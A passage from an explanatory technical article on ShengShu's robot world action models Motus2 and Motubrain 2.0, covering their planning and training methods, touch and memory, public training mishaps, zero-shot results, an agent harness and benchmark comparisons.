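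By contrast, ShengShu's first release of Motus, on 16 December 2025, included the pretrained weights and the training code, so other groups could run the model and train it on their own robots.

ShengShu has also promised to open-source Motubrain 2.0. On 21 October, TMTPost's *生数科技Motubrain 2.0开启为期半月的训练全流程直播* (2026) described the release as imminent, and on 26 November Leiphone was still reporting that it would come soon. According to Leiphone, developers will be able to run the new model on an Astribot S1 or an AgileX PiPER arm without training it for each task. ShengShu ran 5,624 valid real-robot evaluations of the model during training, compared with the 22 scored trials it published for the April model.

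## Motus2 and Motubrain 2.0: judging predicted outcomes and attempting untrained tasks

The version of Motubrain that ShengShu announced in April had no sense of touch and no memory beyond its recent camera images, and it needed recordings from every new robot. It also learned only by imitation, so it could not learn from its own failures. Two later systems each address some of these limitations. Motus2, from September, controls robot hands with fingers and adds touch, a longer memory and a way to learn from predicted results. Motubrain 2.0, from November, is meant to let a robot attempt tasks without training for each one.

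### Choosing between predicted futures

Suppose a robot is screwing in a light bulb and the bulb sticks. Gao Qingzhe's DoNews column *Motus2如何让世界模型形成反馈闭环* (2026) lists three things the robot could try: keep turning and risk stripping the thread, change its grip, or turn the bulb back half a turn to realign the thread. A world model can predict the result of each, but the robot also needs a way to judge which result is best.

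Motus2 therefore gives one network three jobs. It proposes actions, predicts what the cameras would show if the robot carried them out, and scores how far that result would advance the task. In *Motus2*, these are the policy, the simulator and the evaluator:

p(actions, future video, progress | context) = p(actions | context) × p(future video | context, actions) × p(progress | context, actions, future video)

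The context consists of the instruction, the robot's current joint positions and its recent camera images. Attention rules enforce the order of the three terms. Action tokens can't draw on the future video, but video tokens can draw on the actions, and an extra token for the score can draw on both. All three jobs use the same weights, initialized from Alibaba's Wan video model.

With all three switched on, the robot plans as follows:

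1. The network proposes several action chunks.
2. It predicts a short video for each.
3. It scores each video.
4. The robot carries out the chunk with the highest score, records new images and starts again.

In ordinary use, Motus2 skips steps 2 and 3 and predicts only the actions. This saves a lot of computation, but as in Fast-WAM, the actions don't benefit from any predicted future. Zhou and colleagues found that this design did badly when the scene changed. Motus2's main tests use tasks with their own training recordings, so they don't show whether it has the same weakness.

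To train the evaluator, the researchers label each segment of a successful recording with the share of the remaining time that it takes up:

progress = Δt / (T − t)

Here T is the length of the recording, t is when the segment starts and Δt is the segment's length. In a 20-second pour, a two-second segment that starts at 10 seconds gets 2/10, or 0.2. One that starts at 16 seconds gets 2/4, or 0.5, and the last two seconds get 1. Segments from failed attempts, and from recordings unrelated to the task, get the same number with a minus sign.

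These labels are crude. If a robot grips the bottle well but drops it ten seconds later, the good grip apparently gets a negative label too. But similar grips in successful recordings get positive labels, so the network should learn an average that reflects how often such a grip leads to success.

Recordings of failed attempts train only the simulator and the evaluator, not the policy. This is sensible because the policy shouldn't imitate overfilling a glass, but the network needs to have learned what overfilling looks like to predict and avoid it.

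### Training on the scores

Planning picks the best of the proposed chunks without making the next proposals any better. To improve the proposals, Motus2 uses DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method for diffusion models. The network proposes a group of chunks for a recorded situation, predicts and scores their results, and turns each score V into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((V − mean) / standard deviation, −1, 1)

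where "clip" limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. Take four ways of tilting a bottle, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the weights are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

The software then adds noise to each chunk, as in ordinary flow matching, and compares two predicted velocities: v from the network in training, and v_ref from a slowly updated copy of it. Training minimizes

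loss = weight·‖v⁺ − target‖² + (1 − weight)·‖v⁻ − target‖²

with v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_ref + β·v and v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_ref − β·v. The target is the velocity that would reproduce the chunk, and β controls the size of the change.

Suppose β is 1, the copy predicts a velocity of 1.0 and the target is 1.4. For a chunk with weight 1, the loss is smallest at v = 1.4, so the network becomes more likely to propose that chunk. For a chunk with weight 0, the loss is smallest at v = 0.6, which is as far below 1.0 as the target is above it. With a weight of 0.5, the loss is smallest at 1.0, so the network doesn't change.

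Motus2, which ShengShu Technology calls "self-evolving", trains on its own predictions while the robot stays still. It doesn't improve from day to day while in use. The training changes only the weights related to actions. The video backbone and the evaluator stay frozen, so training can't correct errors in either. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that a fast tilt fills the glass neatly, training will favor fast tilts.

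The weights are also relative, so if all four tilts would spill the drink, the least bad one still gets a high weight. As a safeguard, the researchers add one recorded human action to every group and always give it a weight of 1.

### Four more successes in 40 trials

The headline of DeepTech深科技's *机器人开始学会“三思而后行”？* (2026) credits Motus2 with raising the success rate to 75%. That number comes from two tasks, putting down a phone and handling differently shaped objects with several fingers, with 20 trials each:

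| Version | Put Phone | Multi-Finger | Average | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus2 | 60% | 70% | 65.0% | 26 |
| With planning | 65% | 70% | 67.5% | 27 |
| With training on the scores | 65% | 80% | 72.5% | 29 |
| With both | 70% | 80% | 75.0% | 30 |

The whole gain is four successes. With 40 trials per version, that is 10 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is also about 10 points. Each version started from the same 20 arrangements of objects, which reduces the random variation somewhat, but the gain could still easily be due to chance. Planning on its own added one success, and it required the network to generate and score several videos before every chunk.

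A larger test compared different starting points for the same training on five tasks, again with 20 trials each:

| Starting point | Average success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0% |
| Wan, without first-person video | 0% |
| Wan, with first-person video | 51% |
| The same, with a further stage of robot data | 84% |

These gaps are far too large to be luck, and they show how much the first-person video of people and the later training on robots helped. The comparison with π0.5 is less informative because π0.5 learned mostly from robots with simple grippers, while these hands have 20 or more joints each. π0.5 failed all 100 trials, even those that involved placing a ball, but so did the version built on Wan that had no video of human hands. Motus2's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from its data on hands, and the result is weak evidence on whether predicting video helps.

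### Learning about hands from people

Motus2 learned from about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings. One open dataset, Egocentric-100K, supplied 100,500 of them. About 17,400 hours came from stereo cameras, whose two views make it easier to judge depth and locate the fingers. The researchers converted the hand data in every recording to a common format of 134 numbers.

The stage on robots used little more than 100 hours of data, including tens of hours from people wearing sensor gloves. It's impressive that so little data raised the average from 51% to 84%, although the robot also had recordings of each task.

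The researchers measured how well networks trained on 2,000 to 20,000 hours of stereo recordings predicted human hand movements they hadn't trained on. The error followed

error ≈ 0.101 − 0.005 × ln(hours)

so each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.0035. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 hours takes it from 0.063 to 0.051, a drop of nearly a fifth. The benefit is steady but expensive, because every further step needs twice as much data as the one before. The formula also describes errors in predicting people's movements, and the paper has no matching curve for success on robots. Oddly, 20,000 hours is more than the 17,400 hours of stereo recordings in the paper's own list of data. The larger number may be rounded or come from a different count.

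### Touch and memory

Cameras often can't show whether a finger is pressing on a paper cup or barely touching it. Motus2 has an extra network for this, small enough to react quickly. The main network denoises an action chunk only partway, to a noise level σ. Just before the robot carries out each short part of the chunk, the touch network takes the latest readings from the fingers and finishes the denoising:

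final action = partly denoised action − σ × predicted velocity

Suppose σ is 0.3 and the partly denoised plan puts a finger at 0.52, where a higher number means a tighter grip. A predicted velocity of 0.4 gives a final position of 0.40. If the cup starts to slip, the touch network might predict 0.1 instead, which gives 0.49 and a firmer grip without running the main network again. During training, the touch network also learns to predict the forces that will follow each movement.

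Touch raised the success rate from 65% to 75% for pulling a paper cup from a stack and from 55% to 70% for tearing paper. That is five more successes in 40 trials, so the evidence is about as weak as it is for planning, but the improvement is more believable because there is an obvious reason for touch to help with these tasks.

Touch data can't yet be collected on the scale that first-person video has been, and *Motus2* names this as the system's main limitation. A sensor glove stretches and folds as the hand moves, which produces readings even when the hand touches nothing. Robot hands also have different proportions from human ones, so recordings from a person's glove don't transfer directly.

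For memory, Motus2 normally keeps a fixed number of recent images and drops the oldest. The researchers tested two ways to keep more on tasks where the robot needs something it saw earlier:

| Memory | What the network keeps | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | first and most recent images in full, the rest compressed | 52% | 25% |
| Complete | every image in full | 78% | 57.5% |

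Keeping everything worked much better, but it makes each prediction slower as the task goes on, which is a problem for a chore that takes half an hour. The test didn't include the normal short memory, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on the short memory.

### Motubrain 2.0

Motubrain 2.0 returns to Vidu as its starting point. Leiphone describes the main changes from the April model, most of which deal with problems that the earlier design had left open:

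| | Motubrain, April | Motubrain 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | undisclosed | 20 billion |
| Streams | text, video, actions | text, video, actions, 3D geometry |
| Action format | 20 numbers for two arms | 55 numbers for people and robots |
| Training data | hours undisclosed | 2.5 million hours |
| Denoising steps | 30 | 4 |
| Joining one chunk to the next | blends the old and new plans | continues from actions already under way |

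The new 3D geometry stream works with depth, which would help a robot judge how far the bottle's neck is from the glass. The published results don't isolate the stream's effect.

The 55-number format, Canonical55, describes the movements of human hands and different robot arms in the same way, by measuring them relative to the main camera. This fixes a weakness of the April format, in which two robots with differently turned coordinate axes could report different numbers for the same pouring motion. However, engineers must know exactly where the camera sits relative to the arms, and "up" in the camera's frame changes when the camera tilts.

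About 2 million of the 2.5 million hours are internet video. The other 500,000 show people or robots handling things, and include first-person video, footage of remote-controlled robots, and recordings from handheld grippers that a person operates like tongs. That is nearly four times as much as Motus2's collection.

Adding human video in the shared format improved the model's success on tasks it had not been trained for. According to ITBear's *生数科技25天直播训练，20B世界动作模型五项登顶* (2026), the team compared two versions with similar amounts of data from the target robot. The version with human video averaged 73.4% success on four real tasks, compared with 52.2% for the version without it. On one of them, hanging up headphones, success rose from 35% to 80%. But the labels had to be very accurate. When about 5% were wrong, the model confused left and right, and the team eventually cut the error rate to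 between 0.1% and 0.5%.

ShengShu reduced the denoising steps from 30 to 4 by distillation, which the April report mentioned but didn't describe. It also replaced the April model's blending of old and new plans with the training-time version of real-time chunking. Each step of a 20-billion-parameter network is still slow, and ShengShu hasn't published the delay for each prediction, so the network's speed is hard to compare with the April model's 11 predictions per second.

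### Twenty-five days of training in public

ShengShu began livestreaming the training on 21 October, when the team cautioned that the results still had to be tested. TMTPost reported that the stream was planned to last half a month, but it lasted 25 days, or 600 hours, and covered 200,000 training steps. The team tested 19 saved versions of the model on real robots, in 5,624 valid trials. That averages almost 300 trials per version, enough to detect a change of about ten percentage points in the overall success rate.

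Early in the stream, the robots got worse as training went on. The team first checked whether the model was running the same way it had been trained, then traced the fault to a batch of data in which someone had swapped the labels for opening and closing the gripper. A robot that learned from these recordings might open its hand just as it lifted the bottle. The team discarded the weights and restarted training from step zero, which Leiphone says cost millions, without naming a currency.

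In a later mistake, the team added the full dataset without adjusting the sampling weights, which determine how often training draws on each source of data. Success fell from 62% to 45%. As a hypothetical example, adding a large batch of other data might reduce recordings of the target robot from 10% of the training examples to 2%. The network would then train on much less data from the robot that the team was testing.

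Neither mistake is unusual, and other laboratories probably make similar ones without telling anyone. Companies rarely show such mistakes in public, and these give outsiders a better idea of how this kind of training goes wrong than the April report did.

In the tests, the ordinary training loss had a correlation of only about 0.1 with success on real robots, while the error in fully generated actions had a correlation above 0.9, ITBear reports. A falling training loss is therefore poor evidence that a robot is improving. The loss measures one denoising step at a random noise level, but the robot carries out the result of all the steps. The loss also can't reveal wrong labels, because a network that learns from them to close the gripper at the wrong moment can still have a low loss.

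### Tasks without their own training

Tan Hengkai, one of the model's main developers, told Leiphone that he most wanted people to remember Motubrain 2.0 for its "zero-shot" ability, meaning that it can attempt a task without any training on it. Companies use the term loosely. Pouring into a new glass is much easier for a model that has trained on pouring than for one that hasn't, although both might have the same success rate.

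ShengShu's results involve several kinds of help:

| Test | Help with the task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four real tasks | none | 73.4% success |
| Seven RoboTwin tasks | watches a video | 69.5% success |
| Six real tasks | watches a video | average score of 83.5 |
| Inserting chopsticks | trains on 1 demonstration | 70% success |
| Opening a bottle and pouring | trains on 30 demonstrations | 92.5% success |
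| Sorting on a moving conveyor | trains on 50 demonstrations | 98.3% success |

A robot might score 83.5 while leaving many tasks unfinished, because the score isn't a success rate. The April model's flower task showed how much such a score can leave out.

The tests with a video use a method called ICL-WAM, named after the "in-context learning" of language models. A language model can often continue a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. With ICL-WAM, the robot's model receives a video of someone doing a task and then attempts the same task. A person could then teach a robot to set the table by filming the task once, without retraining the model.

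These are much stronger tests of new tasks than anything in the April report, where the model was tuned on 100 demonstrations of each household task. The seven RoboTwin tasks are especially clear tests because the benchmark defines them and the model had not trained on them. RoboTwin's simulated robot and tables may still have been familiar, so the result is better evidence about new tasks than about new surroundings.

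The ability is also limited to the Astribot and AgileX robots. Tan acknowledged that the team hadn't had time to adapt Motubrain 2.0 to others. ShengShu has reduced the need for data on each task, but engineers still have to adapt the model to each new type of robot.

### An agent on top

Motubrain 2.0 also comes with an agent system, Motubrain-Harness. A vision-language model interprets the request and divides it into steps, and the world action model carries them out. Wang Zeyuan, another of the main developers, compares the world action model to a person's muscle memory. The April model worked without a separate planner, so adding one partly reverses ShengShu's argument for a single unified brain.

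Across 32 paired trials of four household tasks, the world action model succeeded 22% of the time on its own, even though its training had included the instructions, and 91% of the time with the planning agent. On six tabletop tasks, the agent raised the success rate from 15% to 67%.

But much of that improvement comes from 15 skills that the team wrote in advance. Without them, success on the tabletop tasks fell from 67% to 21%, only six points above the world action model alone. A skill might tell the agent how to check that a gripper holds a bottle before it moves on. The planner evidently needs such human-written instructions to be useful.

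ShengShu used the same system for an experiment in "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Thirteen Astribot robots did household tasks for 20 days, and 3,137 attempts counted toward the results. After failures, the system's skills and tool settings changed, which produced six versions in all. The weights of the world action model stayed the same throughout. The time, tokens and success rates come from ITBear, and dividing the costs by the success rate gives the last two rows:

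| | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 44% | 63% |
| Success, tasks that involve moving around | 13% | 57% |
| Time per attempt | 144 s | 487 s |
| Language-model tokens per attempt | 0.67 million | 5.19 million |
| Time per success | 5.5 min | 12.9 min |
| Tokens per success | 1.5 million | 8.2 million |

The robots became more reliable, but also much slower and more expensive. Some of the gain in reliability may come from spending more time on each attempt. ShengShu could have tested this by giving the first version eight minutes per task as well. The large gain on tasks that involve moving around is harder to explain by extra time, since the first version almost always failed at them.

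The term "recursive" applies only loosely. Recursive self-improvement usually means that each version of a system gets better at producing the next. Here the improvement took place in the software around the model, and ITBear doesn't report how much of the revision people did. The result is closer to a repair log that the agent consults, which can still be valuable. The team diagnosed 691 problems, and changes to skills and tool settings could fix 84% of them. More than 99% had appeared on at least two robots, so a fix found on one machine would usually help the others. Four robots working in parallel discovered new kinds of failure only about twice as fast as one, which suggests that they often ran into the same problems.

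ShengShu next plans to train the world action model on what the agent achieves through many rounds of reasoning. If that works, a robot could keep some of the gain without taking eight minutes on each task. It would also be the first time the loop changed the model's weights.

### RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a newer and harder benchmark than RoboTwin. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and 18 tasks for three kinds of real robot. The simulated tasks test five abilities:

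- **Generalization:** doing a task with different backgrounds, lighting and objects. Up to 25 other objects clutter the table, compared with 10 in RoboTwin 2.0.
- **Memory:** using something that is no longer visible. In one task, an object disappears along a conveyor and the robot later has to pick another of the same type. In another, the robot must copy the order in which a second arm put objects into a basket.
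- **Precision:** accurate placement and alignment.
- **Long-horizon:** completing a long sequence of steps.
- **Open:** following instructions with an open vocabulary.

AI MMLab Club, a nonprofit foundation, runs the leaderboard without commercial funding. That makes RoboDojo better evidence than tests that ShengShu designed for itself.

Leiphone gives these overall scores, which are points and not success rates:

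| Model | Type | RoboDojo score |
|---|---|---|
| Motubrain 2.0 | world action model | 41.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general language model | 39.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | general language model | 28.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | general language model | 27.60 |

ShengShu says Motubrain 2.0 ranks first on five of six robot benchmarks. On RoboDojo, the first place is for an average of 49.95 that leaves out the Open tasks. If the overall score is a plain average of the five abilities, Motubrain 2.0's score for Open can be worked out:

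5 × 41.28 − 4 × 49.95 = 6.6

That would be a very low score for the ability most closely tied to language, perhaps because Motubrain, unlike Motus, contains no vision-language model. Such a weakness would also explain why ShengShu's agent system uses a separate model to interpret instructions.

### General language models as robot controllers

The closest competitor in that table is Claude Opus 5.5, a general language model. It scores within two points of a model trained on 500,000 hours of people and robots handling things.

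A language model produces text, so other software has to turn its output into movements. Typically, the model receives camera images and can call tools, such as one that finds an object's position and another that moves the gripper there. Conventional motion-planning software then calculates the joint angles. To pour a drink, the model might locate the bottle, close the gripper around its neck, check a new image, and then lift and tilt the bottle.

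With this approach, the same model can interpret an unusual request, plan the steps and detect that the glass is already full. It needs no recordings from the robot and improves with each new version. But a large language model is slow to respond, and a tool that moves the gripper from point to point is poorly suited to a liquid that keeps flowing while the model processes its next step. World action models are much better at making continuous corrections.

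The scores also depend on the tools, so the table is not a ranking of how well each model understands the physical world. ShengShu's own agent lost more than two-thirds of its successes when the team removed the 15 prepared skills, so a general model with good tools could easily beat a better model with poor ones. Differences in tools may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both from Anthropic, are almost 12 points apart.

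The RoboDojo scores also can't be compared with Motubrain-Harness's 91% and 67%, because those are success rates on ShengShu's own tasks, with skills written for them. A more useful comparison would run Motubrain 2.0 with its agent on RoboDojo, alongside a general model that has the same tools and time limit. If language is the weak point, the agent should raise the Open score more than the others.

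Tan thinks world models and VLAs could merge, perhaps even within a language model. In an October report cited by Leiphone, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that no dominant design had yet emerged for robots that perceive, decide and act in one system.

### Waiting for the weights

The promised open release of Motubrain 2.0 includes the main model, the agent system, 60 of the team's tools for checking data, and a smaller "Nano" model with 8.33 billion parameters. ITBear still listed the release as upcoming on 27 November. Nano is clearly weaker than the main model, averaging 75.2% on RoboTwin and 66.7% on three real tasks, but more laboratories could run it.

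ShengShu also plans to release 1,000 hours of recordings from real robots, in stages. The first batch has 36,688 recordings from 21 types of robot, about 288 hours in total. The recordings could be as useful as the weights to researchers who want to train their own models. The checking tools would help too, since a few swapped gripper labels caused ShengShu so much trouble.
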